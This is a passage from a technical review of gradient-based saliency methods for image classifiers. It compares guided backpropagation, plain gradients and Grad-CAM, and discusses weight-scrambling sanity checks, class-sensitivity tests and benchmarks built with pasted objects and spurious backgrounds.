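With $R$ at every layer and no backward ReLU, the maps for "dog" and "cat" stay at right angles however many layers there are. If a backward ReLU follows each multiplication, "dog" goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then (0, 2), while "cat" stays at (0, 1), so after two layers both point in the same direction. With $B$, the backward ReLU has the opposite effect. "Dog" becomes (2, 0) and then (4, 0), while "cat" becomes (0, 2) and then (0, 4), so they stay at right angles. No equally general theorem can therefore hold for guided backpropagation, and whether it loses the class depends on the weights.

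In trained networks, guided backpropagation apparently converges to nearly the same direction whatever signal it starts from. Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at the final layer with random vectors, propagated them back through the network, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs at each layer. They used 200 ImageNet photographs, with five random vectors for each. Guided backpropagation reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The plain gradient does not converge in this way.

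In convolutional layers, the similarity was computed separately at each position. A value of 0.99 therefore means that the pattern at a position hardly depends on what backpropagation started from, but the strength at each position could still differ between classes. The measurement better explains why the outlines stay the same than why the map stays on the same object.

The result does help rule out one proposed cause. Gu and colleagues attributed the loss of class information in such methods to missing ReLU masks and pooling switches. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and guided backpropagation is evidence for their view, since it uses both and still loses class information.

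### The alignment account

Zheng and colleagues object that no existing theory covers both kinds of method. The image-recovery theorem covers guided backpropagation but not the positive-only methods, and the rank-one theorem does the opposite, even though the maps look much alike. They propose a single condition that both kinds of method meet.

Let $A$ be the activations that enter a layer, $w_i$ the weights of its $i$-th unit, and $r_i$ the signal that this unit receives from above. Plain backpropagation sends down a vector $g$ whose inner product with $A$ is

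$$\langle A, g \rangle = \sum_i r_i \max(0, z_i), \qquad z_i = w_i^T A$$

Zheng and colleagues call a method a "negative filtering rule" if it increases this inner product by deleting terms from the backward pass. Guided backpropagation is one because $\max(0, z_i)$ is never negative, so deleting the negative $r_i$ removes only negative or zero terms. If two units have $z = (3, 2)$ and $r = (1, -2)$, the inner product is 3 − 4 = −1 with the plain gradient and 3 with guided backpropagation.

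A larger inner product doesn't guarantee a closer match, however, because the vector may also have grown in other directions. Suppose $A = (1, 0)$ and two units have the weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 1) and receive the signals 2 and −2. The plain gradient is (1.8, 0), which points along $A$. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 2), which has a larger inner product with $A$ but a cosine similarity of only 0.71. The condition is therefore not sufficient on its own, and the account depends on its two theorems.

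For a network with one hidden layer, this account makes weaker assumptions than Nie and colleagues do, since the weights need not be Gaussian. For deeper networks, it assumes that filters have equal length and are at right angles to one another. The first layer of VGG-16 can't meet this condition, because it has 64 filters with 27 weights each, and at most 27 such filters can be at right angles to one another. Trained filters also differ in length, so for trained networks the account relies on measurements, as rival accounts do.

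They also treat the damage from removing connections as evidence against the rank-one theorem, which they take to imply that no change to the top layers' weights should affect the map. The test is less decisive than they suggest. The fc1 layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs spread over 49 positions, so keeping 0.25% of them leaves about 63, and some positions may receive no signal. Sixt and colleagues say that convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, so their account also allows a position that receives no signal to stay blank.

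The alignment account doesn't conflict with Nie and colleagues about the missing background, since it relies on the same filtering they found in their layer-by-layer test.

### A function added to every logit

The plain gradient has no backward ReLU to pull different classes together. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give another reason why its maps could agree across classes without explaining any decision. One can add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and the softmax cancels it:

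$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

All the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g$. Two tiny networks with the inputs $x$ and $z$ show the effect:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | $2x$ and $x$ | $2x + 5z$ and $x + 5z$ |
| Probability of the first class | $1/(1+e^{-x})$ | $1/(1+e^{-x})$ |
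| Gradient of the first logit for $(x, z)$ | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of the second logit for $(x, z)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |

The networks output the same probabilities for every input. In Network 2, both maps peak at $z$, although $z$ does not affect the probabilities. If $g$ were a function that rises when any object is in the picture, every class's map would highlight the object, and none would show why one class scored higher than another.

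Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a network from a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Then they applied Grad-CAM, a related method that uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer. The heatmaps, which had marked a football, the lines on a pitch or a dog, moved to the top left corner, while the network's output probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not remove the extra term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the term is zero. They didn't test the plain gradient, but the term would enter it in the same way.

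The proof is exact, and someone can exploit it deliberately, but there is a reason to doubt that ordinary training produces such a function. The derivative of the usual training loss with respect to logit $c$ is $P_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero over all classes, so a step of ordinary gradient descent doesn't change the average of the classes' final-layer weights. That average stays at its random starting value, which is close to zero for 1,000 classes. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights, brings it closer still. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately, don't preserve the average exactly. A normally trained classifier should therefore contain little that raises all its logits equally.

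Groups of logits can still move together. Fur might raise the scores of all the mammals and lower those of all the vehicles. The usual display drops the sign of the derivative, so a pixel whose derivative is 0.8 for "beagle" and −0.8 for "minivan" looks equally bright in both maps. The two maps would then highlight the same pixels even though those pixels help to decide between the classes.

### Gradients as a picture of typical images

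If training constrains the logit gradients so little, it is odd that they have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also model the images, with $e^{S_c(x)}$ proportional to how common the image $x$ is among images of class $c$. The gradient would then show which pixels to change to make the image more typical of class $c$, not what separates that class from others.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer ResNet. One was trained normally, one with a penalty that brought its implied model of images closer to the data, one with a penalty that pushed that model further away, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked least relevant and measured how well the network's accuracy held up. The network whose implied model was pushed away from the data did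 worst, and the one whose model was brought closer and the one with smaller gradients did best.

A network that copes well with missing pixels would score well on this test even with a poor map. They therefore repeated the test, using all four networks' maps to delete pixels only from the ordinary network's inputs. The maps from the network brought closer to the data and from the one with smaller gradients did better than the ordinary network's own. This makes it harder to read a gradient map as an account of one particular network, because other networks' maps better identified the pixels the ordinary network could do without.

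The experiments support a link between the implied model and the quality of the gradients, but they don't establish its cause. Srinivas and Fleuret generated images from each network and had an independent classifier label them. The classifier recognised 80% of the images from the network with the gradient penalty and 73% of those from the network trained to model the data, so smoother gradients may be the cause. Their suggestion that ordinary training produces the same alignment by accident remains a conjecture. The experiments also provide little evidence about backgrounds, because the object fills most of the frame in many CIFAR images.

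### Gradients that compare classes

One way to remove a shared function is to take the gradient of a difference between two logits. In both networks of the table, the gradient of the first logit minus the second is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out $z$. The logarithm of a class's probability works too, because its gradient is a weighted average of such differences:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \sum_k P_k \,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k)$$

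Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compare logits, probabilities and log-probabilities, and generally favour probabilities. Plain gradient maps for probabilities and log-probabilities are identical after rescaling, because the gradient of $P_c$ is $P_c$ times the gradient of $\log P_c$, and $P_c$ is the same for every pixel. This agrees with their example, where Grad-CAM gave barely distinguishable heatmaps for the two. The choice did matter for a method that adds up gradients from several versions of the image, because $P_c$ varies between versions.

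However, these gradients shrink when the network is confident. In the example, the derivative of $\log P_1$ with respect to $x$ is $1 - P_1$, which is 0.5 at $x = 0$ but only 0.007 at $x = 5$. Rescaling makes the map visible again, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small disturbances from training can overwhelm such small values. Lerma and Lucas therefore accept that methods prone to this problem may work better with logits. The gradient of a logit difference avoids this problem, since in the example it is 1 for every $x$.

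The comparison class also affects the map. "Husky minus wolf" may highlight the snow, while "husky minus teapot" may highlight the whole dog, and both can be correct. Log-probability gradients weight each comparison by the other class's probability. If a network gives "husky" 98%, "wolf" 1.5% and everything else 0.5%, three quarters of the total weight falls on "husky minus wolf", which makes the map the wrong one for explaining why the network detected a dog at all.

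Srinivas and Fleuret point out that two networks that behave almost identically can have very different gradients, even without a shared function. For example, adding a ripple such as $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by up to 10. This is a mathematical possibility, and they don't show that trained networks contain such ripples.

None of this fixes guided backpropagation. If the backward pass starts from the difference of two logits, a function added separately to both receives a signal of 1 − 1 = 0 and disappears. But the rest of the signal still passes through every backward ReLU, and different starting signals still converge.

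### Where the explanations compete

The explanations for guided backpropagation mostly fit together. Filtering explains why the background is missing, and the convergence of different starting signals explains why the outlines stay the same for every class. Exact results exist only for random or idealised networks and for methods that pass back only positive contributions. For trained networks, the evidence for both explanations comes from measurements.

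For the plain gradient, filtering and a shared function are competing explanations with different predictions. If a shared function kept the map on the object, a map based on probabilities would lose that function and could move elsewhere. If the ReLU masks keep it there, the map should stay on the object. Lerma and Lucas computed heatmaps from both kinds of score on VGG19 before altering the network. In their examples, both heatmaps marked the football, the lines on the pitch and the dog. This speaks against a large shared function in that network, but it doesn't show that the masks hold the map in place, because the football and the pitch lines are in the same photograph and the heatmap moved from one to the other when the class changed. Two photographs and a related method are also weak evidence about the plain gradient.

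## Experiments that change the class, the weights or the labels

Researchers have compared maps for two classes on the same photograph and reached opposite conclusions about the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues write that its map changes greatly from class to class. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the masks, swapped the starting unit, and concluded that choosing another class doesn't move the map to another object. Nie and colleagues cite that paper as earlier confirmation of their finding, which hides the disagreement.

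### Two random classes

For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two class scores at random, computed the maps $s_a$ and $s_b$, and measured the distance between them over all pixel values $p$:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_p \big(s_a(p) - s_b(p)\big)^2}$$

In a trained VGG-16, the average distance between maps for different classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. The same was true in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the plain gradient map is noise for every class. A large distance therefore shows that the derivatives depend on the class, but not that the map highlights a different part of the photograph.

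A photograph of six pixels is enough to show why. Suppose four pixels lie on a dog and two on the grass:

| | On the dog | On the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Map for "dog" | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Map for "cat", same place | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Map for "cat", other place | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4.24, 4.24 |

Both "cat" maps are 8.5 away from the "dog" map, although one lies on the dog and the other on the grass. If the display uses absolute values, the "dog" map and the "cat" map in the same place become identical.

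Mahendran and Vedaldi compared their maps by eye, which shows whether the patch has moved but not which speckles have changed sign. The two findings are compatible if the ReLU masks determine where the plain gradient is strong, while the class mainly determines the signs and the fine pattern there. This is a conjecture, because neither paper measured both properties on the same maps. One could test it by correlating the maps for each pair of classes twice, first using signed values and then using heavily blurred absolute values. If the conjecture is right, the first correlation will be far lower than the second.

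*There and Back Again* (2020) provides some support. It compared VGG-16 maps for the most and least probable classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. The two maps were negatively correlated when gradients were summed over channels with their signs intact. This is probably because the most probable class has positive weights for many of the units that the photograph activates, while the least probable class has negative ones. Backpropagation then sends roughly opposite signals through the same masks, and displaying absolute values would hide this difference in sign.

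However, the class probably has some influence on where the map is strong. In the pointing game, the plain gradient's highest point fell on small named objects more often than the centre of the picture did.

There is less dispute about guided backpropagation. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) also correlated the maps for the most and the least probable class, using two datasets and two pretrained networks. Guided backpropagation had the worst class sensitivity of all the methods tested. The plain gradient did better, but not as well as Grad-CAM or two methods that cover parts of the image and record how the score changes.

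Comparing the most and least probable classes is a lenient test. In one example from *There and Back Again*, the most probable class is a Welsh corgi and the least probable is a black widow spider. People who inspect a map are more likely to want to know why the network chose a corgi over another breed of dog.

### A panda that becomes a busby

Nie and colleagues also changed the network's answer without visibly changing the photograph. They used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the training loss $L$ for the current label:

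$$x' = x + \epsilon\; \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

After this change, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps for "busby" were almost the same as those for "panda", while the plain gradient map changed significantly.

The guided backpropagation result is informative, although it comes from a single photograph. The network's answer changed from an animal to a hat, but a person who saw only the two maps couldn't tell that anything had changed. We would expect this from a method that partly recovers its input, because the two inputs are nearly identical.

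The plain gradient result is harder to interpret because the pixels changed slightly, some ReLUs switched on or off, and the backward pass started from a different class, all at once. Nie and colleagues attribute the new map to both the new label and the new ReLU states. They could have isolated the effect of the class by also computing the map for "panda" on the altered photograph. Another useful control would be a random change of the same size that leaves the prediction unchanged. Satkiewicz and colleagues found that plain gradient maps from ResNet50 vary a lot under small changes to the photograph, so the map might have changed considerably even if the network had still predicted "panda".

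### The two most probable classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, use a more realistic test, comparing the maps for the network's two most probable classes. They mark the strongest 5% of pixels in each map, or about 2,500 pixels for a 224 by 224 photograph, and compute the fraction that the two selections have in common. Two unrelated selections would overlap by about 5%, or 125 pixels.

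Williamson and colleagues then tested statistically whether the median overlap is below 50%. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each combination of dataset and network, kept those that the network classified correctly, and tried five existing methods from the Grad-CAM family on four convolutional networks. With ImageNet images, Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. It passed on DenseNet-201 when they used the last convolutional layer, but when they used the normalisation layer after it, four of the five methods failed, including Grad-CAM.

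These experiments didn't include the plain gradient or guided backpropagation, so they don't settle the dispute over those methods. They do show that a method without a backward ReLU, such as Grad-CAM, can still lack class sensitivity.

Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is generous. A method passes even if its maps share 40% of their strongest pixels, which is eight times the overlap expected by chance. But a high overlap isn't always a fault. If the two most probable classes are terrier and poodle, the evidence for both may well be on the dog's head. The test doesn't separate such pairs from pairs like airplane and barbell, for which Williamson and colleagues say the maps should differ more.

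Their own method, CASE, starts from the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the chosen class $u$ with respect to a late layer. It takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with $u$, averages their gradients to get $\bar\gamma$, and removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points along this average:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2}\, \bar\gamma$$

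CASE passed on all four networks. But on VGG-19, covering the pixels CASE ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.15 for two of the older methods. The pixels that best separate two classes aren't necessarily the ones that most affect either class's score.

### Scrambling the weights in 17 stages

Adebayo and colleagues kept the photograph the same and changed the network's weights instead of the class. They took an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and replaced its parameters with random numbers one block at a time, starting with the layer that produces the logits. After each block, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. By the 17th stage, no trained parameters were left. In a separate experiment, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also ran the tests on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten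 digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), two sets of tiny greyscale images.

The guided backpropagation map did not change at any stage, in any network or dataset. It also stayed almost the same whichever single layer was scrambled. The plain gradient map did change, so the paper counts it as passing and guided backpropagation as failing.

Adebayo and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps for an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones. They used a trained Inception v4 and one with random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor might find the bone outlines in the second map convincing, even though the network that produced it had not been trained.

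"No change" is probably too strong as a general description. In Nie and colleagues' VGG-16 images, a fully random network returned the entire photograph, while the trained one left out much of the background. The difference may be hard to see in a photograph with a plain background, or may be weaker in Inception. Either way, the outlines of the main object remain even when the network has lost everything it learned, and the map is convincing because of those outlines.

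### What the similarity scores measure

Adebayo and colleagues did not rely on their eyes alone. They used four scores, and the choice matters because the scores sometimes disagree.

Two of them are Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the signed values and the other on the absolute values. Both correlate the pixels' ranks within each map instead of their values, so a few very large values can't dominate the result. The two can differ widely. For example, if a six-pixel map is (3, −3, 3, −3, 0, 0) before scrambling and (3, 3, −3, −3, 0, 0) after it, the signed correlation is 0 and the absolute one is 1.

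In Inception v3, the signed correlation similarly fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This happened for the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over versions of the image at different brightness levels, then multiplies the result by the input. But the maps from the two methods that multiply by the input still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, and their absolute correlation remained higher.

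The order of scrambling helps explain this. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers process the photograph as before, so their ReLU masks and pooling switches don't change. The random weights above them send down signals with new signs, which pass through the same masks. This disrupts the signs in the map but leaves much of the pattern of strong and weak areas in place.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the maps change less in these experiments. On MNIST, the background pixels are 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that even an image multiplied by random numbers keeps its visible structure. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the input, which is one reason its maps change more.

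Whether the signed or the absolute score is more appropriate depends on how people will view the map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, recount a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test if the signs are kept. That is a fair defence of the signed scores, but it is less reassuring for someone who views the map in absolute values, as users of the plain gradient commonly do, because the display removes the signs, which are what changed.

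The third score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps $A$ and $B$ one small patch at a time:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is the average value in the patch, $v$ is the variance, and $c_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small. Identical patches score 1. The last score is the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps, recorded in cells of 16 by 16 pixels. It depends more on outlines than on individual pixels.

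Adebayo and colleagues compared plain gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise to find out what a low score looks like. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero. A score of zero therefore means that two maps are no more alike than a map and noise, which is a problem for the test.

### Random labels

In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained networks on the result. Such data contain no rule to learn, so the networks had to memorise the labels. They reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

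The plain gradient maps changed substantially when the network was trained on random labels. The guided maps also changed visibly this time, but they still assigned positive values to most of the digit. Someone who saw only the guided map from this network might take it for a sensible explanation.

A map that marks the digit may be right for both the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. To memorise that one 3 is labelled 7 and another is labelled 1, a network has to respond to the details that distinguish them, and in MNIST those details are all in the strokes. The experiment would be more informative on a dataset where, unlike in MNIST, the network trained on random labels could rely on the background.

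### The comparison with an edge detector

Among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues compared with an edge detector, guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the detector's output, both by eye and by SSIM. These maps also changed least under scrambling. An edge detector would fail both tests because it has no weights to scramble and no labels to learn.

They also multiplied a photograph by the output of the edge detector, which blacks out everything except the edges, and ran the network on the result. The guided map of this image looked much like that of the original photograph, so the edges alone can produce most of the map.

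The resemblance is a useful warning, but the argument depends on the scrambling, because a faithful map of a network that relies on edges would also look like an edge drawing. The guided map of a trained network omits some background edges, so a closer analogy would be an edge detector followed by a filter for familiar patterns.

### Pictures with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test can fail a good method because of the images it uses. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network also responds to it. The two maps would agree even if the method described both networks correctly. Many ImageNet photographs, with a single object in the middle, could have the same effect.

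Yona and Greenfeld present this as a problem of confounding in the sense of causal inference. They want to know how much the map $S$ for an image $x$ depends on whether the network is trained or random. The task $t$ affects both the network, which learns from it, and the images. They therefore average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\; P(T=t \mid X=x)$$

where $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ the random one. If the tasks include only ordinary MNIST, this reduces to the test of Adebayo and colleagues.

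"Confounding" may not be the right word, because Adebayo and colleagues give the same image to both networks, which already blocks the path from the task through the image to the map. The sum is still needed because "the trained network" is a different network for every task. Either way, a method that gives the same map for one trained network and a random one may still give a different map for a network trained to do something else.

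In one experiment, researchers deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a network with random weights, whereas a network trained on ordinary MNIST classification produces almost the same map as a random one.

In another task, each digit had a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to it. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Given the same image, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

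In Yona and Greenfeld's most realistic task, each image joins two small photographs in random order. One shows a class from a group that includes espresso and banana, and the other shows a class from a group that includes baboon and payphone. The label depends only on the photograph from the first group. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 on these images to an accuracy of about 77%. With the fine-tuned network, both methods marked only the espresso in an image of an espresso and a baboon. With a random network, or with the pretrained network before fine-tuning, the methods marked both halves.

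These results refute the claim that guided maps never depend on the weights. But they are example pictures without a score, so they don't show how often the methods succeed. They also compare different networks rather than different classes within one network. The fine-tuned ResNet18 had learned to ignore baboons, so its upper units may have stopped responding to them. If so, the ReLU masks would remove the baboon from the map for any class.

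A harder test would be to place an espresso next to a banana and compute the same network's map for each class. The grids of Rao and colleagues come close to this, because the network is trained to recognise the classes of all four photographs. Guided backpropagation did hardly better on these grids than an evenly spread map. Both results make sense if the guided map shows what the trained filters respond to, since such a map could leave out an object that the network has learned to ignore but couldn't separate two objects that it recognises.

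### What the scrambled network still has in common with the original

Binder and colleagues began with the contradiction that guided backpropagation does badly in tests that scramble the weights, but did better than the plain gradient in their own test of which pixels the network needs. For 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image one by one with blurred copies and measured how quickly the probability of the class fell.

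Part of this advantage may come from the blurring, which removes detail from a patch of fur or lettering but leaves a patch of clear sky looking the same. Any method that selects edges on the main object will therefore do well, whether or not those edges matter to the decision. A comparison with an edge detector restricted to the foreground would have helped test this.

Their criticism of the scrambling test itself is more convincing. It concerns both the scores and the scrambling.

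A map made of random noise gets nearly the best possible score. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance $c_{AB}$ is 0, and the second factor of SSIM shrinks to

$$\frac{k_2}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

With variances of 0.02 and the usual $k_2$ of 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, the SSIM is about 0.02, and noisier maps score even lower. Plain gradient maps of ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so a low score for them could reflect the lost training, the noise or both. Comparing the maps of two networks trained in the same way from different random starts could separate these effects. If their plain gradient maps are just as dissimilar, a low SSIM after scrambling the weights is not evidence that the method responds to what the network learned.

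Scrambling from the top also leaves part of the network intact. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the random ones above. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, $g(\phi(x))$ can't respond to it, whatever weights $g$ has. A correct map must leave this pixel blank before and after the scrambling, which makes the two maps more alike. They demonstrated this on VGG-16 with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score backwards over the pixels. After they scrambled the layers above the twelfth, grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant.

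They add a theorem about a single unit with random weights. Suppose some of its inputs are at least $K$ times as large as the others. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute even more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of large and small inputs. With $K = 10$ and equal numbers, this is about 3%. Parts of the photograph that strongly activate the last trained layer are therefore likely to dominate the output even when everything above is random. The effect is weaker if the small inputs are far more numerous. With a hundred small inputs for every large one, the probability rises to 25%. To get from activations to maps, the argument also needs a method whose values grow with a unit's contribution. This holds for the gradient multiplied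 by the input, but not for the plain gradient, which measures a unit's effect regardless of how active it is.

Skip connections preserve even more of a network's output when a layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. If the outputs stay much the same, a good map should not change much either.

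None of this accounts for guided backpropagation's result at the last of the 17 stages. By then no trained layer is left and the logits no longer depend on anything the network learned, yet Adebayo and colleagues still found the same map. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a map should respond to the weights, but they object to using the score to rank methods and accept it only as a yes-or-no test of whether scrambling has any effect.

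Whether a method passes the weight test can also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on three object detectors. They rated the changes in 15 images by eye, on a scale up to 7. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN.

The top rating arose because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to remove and gives the same noisy maps as the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps that raised the SSIM even though the pattern had shifted across the image, so a high score can be as misleading as a low one.

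### Passing and failing

A failed weight test is informative if scrambling the weights changed what the network does, which one can check by comparing its outputs, and if the score covers the part of the map that people look at. Guided backpropagation on a fully random Inception v3 meets both conditions. The outlines in such a map appear without any learning, so they can't be evidence of what the network learned. However, this failure applies only to the kind of image and network tested. The pairs of photographs show that a guided map can depend on training when the image contains something that the trained filters leave out.

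Passing the weight and label tests of Adebayo and colleagues establishes much less than failing them. Grad-CAM passed, but its maps for the two most probable classes overlapped heavily on three of the four networks that Williamson and colleagues tried.

A map can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Flipping the plain gradient map from left to right, for example, would produce a map that changes with the class, the weights and the labels exactly as much as the original does. The flipped map would get the same scores even though it would highlight the wrong side of the photograph.

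## Experiments in which the decisive part of the image is known

Researchers build images in which they control what decides the label, so that they can detect maps that mark the wrong pixels. For example, they might paste dogs onto landscapes and train a network to name only the landscape. A map that explains this network should be strong on the landscape and weak on the dog, even though the dog is the most conspicuous thing in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld ran a test of this kind with paired photographs, without scoring the maps, and found that both maps followed the half that decided the label.

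### One set of images, two networks

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM. They cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, cornfields and bamboo forests. Every combination has 1,000 images, so knowing the object doesn't help guess the scene. They then trained two networks on these images, both starting from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

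To check that the networks relied on different parts of the image, they measured accuracy with one part missing:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. The object network is lost without the object, while the scene network does slightly better without it.

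BAM has three scores, which all use the average strength of a map inside the object's outline. If $e_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average over the region $c$ for network $f$ and image $x$ is

$$g_c(f, x) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{p \in c} e_p(f, x)$$

The model contrast score is the average of $g_c$ for the object network minus the average for the scene network on the same images. It should be high because the object matters only for the object network's classification.

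The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the region has a lower value when it contains the pasted object than when it shows the original scene. For a randomly chosen region, the rate is about 50%.

The input independence rate measures whether a map reacts to something that barely changes the output. Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until a network gave almost the same logits with or without it. They then counted the images in which the dog changed $g_c$ by less than 10%.

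The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did best on the two scores that compare images. Most of the other methods reacted strongly to the neutral dog in over 80% of the images. But the plain gradient's model contrast score was low. One likely reason is that a few extreme speckles set the scale of the map, which leaves most of its values close to zero. The score is the drop in the map's average value on the object when the scene network replaces the object network. A drop from 0.08 to 0.04 therefore scores only 0.04, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.3 in a smooth map scores 0.3, even though both averages halve. The input dependence rate doesn't have this problem because it depends only on which of two values is lower.

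Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient in a further experiment, in which Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. They pasted dogs into one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, a dog was good evidence for that class, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's response to the dog weakened as the dog became less important. The plain gradient changed much less, and the guided map hardly changed, still showing the dog's edges for every network.

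The input dependence rate is an imperfect measure of correctness because it relies on the assumption that the pasted object matters less to the scene network than what it covers. Removing the object raised the network's confidence in most images but not all (86.7% in the text and apparently 79.5% in a table), so even a perfect map might not reach 100%.

The neutral dog can also contain pixels that affect the score but whose effects cancel. Suppose a score is $3a - 3b$. Changing the two pixels from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leaves the score at 0. The plain gradient is (3, −3) in both cases and passes the test. The gradient multiplied by the input changes from (0, 0) to (3, −3) and fails, although both pixels do affect the score. A map that fails therefore reacts to something with no net effect, which the network doesn't necessarily ignore. Guided backpropagation is prone to failing this way because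 the backward ReLU removes the negative half of such a cancellation.

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but they don't claim that a method that does well on pasted objects will be right about real photographs.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

A more direct way to test whether the maps move to the background is to train a network that relies on the background to classify images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers to tell birds from dogs. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network reached 97% accuracy on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

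They used SSIM to compare the maps of 190 images with two masks. One mask is 1 on the background and 0 on the animal. The other is this mask multiplied by the method's map of the same background without an animal.

| Method | Plain mask | Mask weighted by the method's own map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| DeconvNet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

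VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when one adds noise to the image. A map of pure noise scored almost zero. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a spurious background, and their example pictures do show strong responses on the sky and the bamboo. Both maps succeed here, and their preference for the foreground can evidently disappear when a network has learned to rely on something else.

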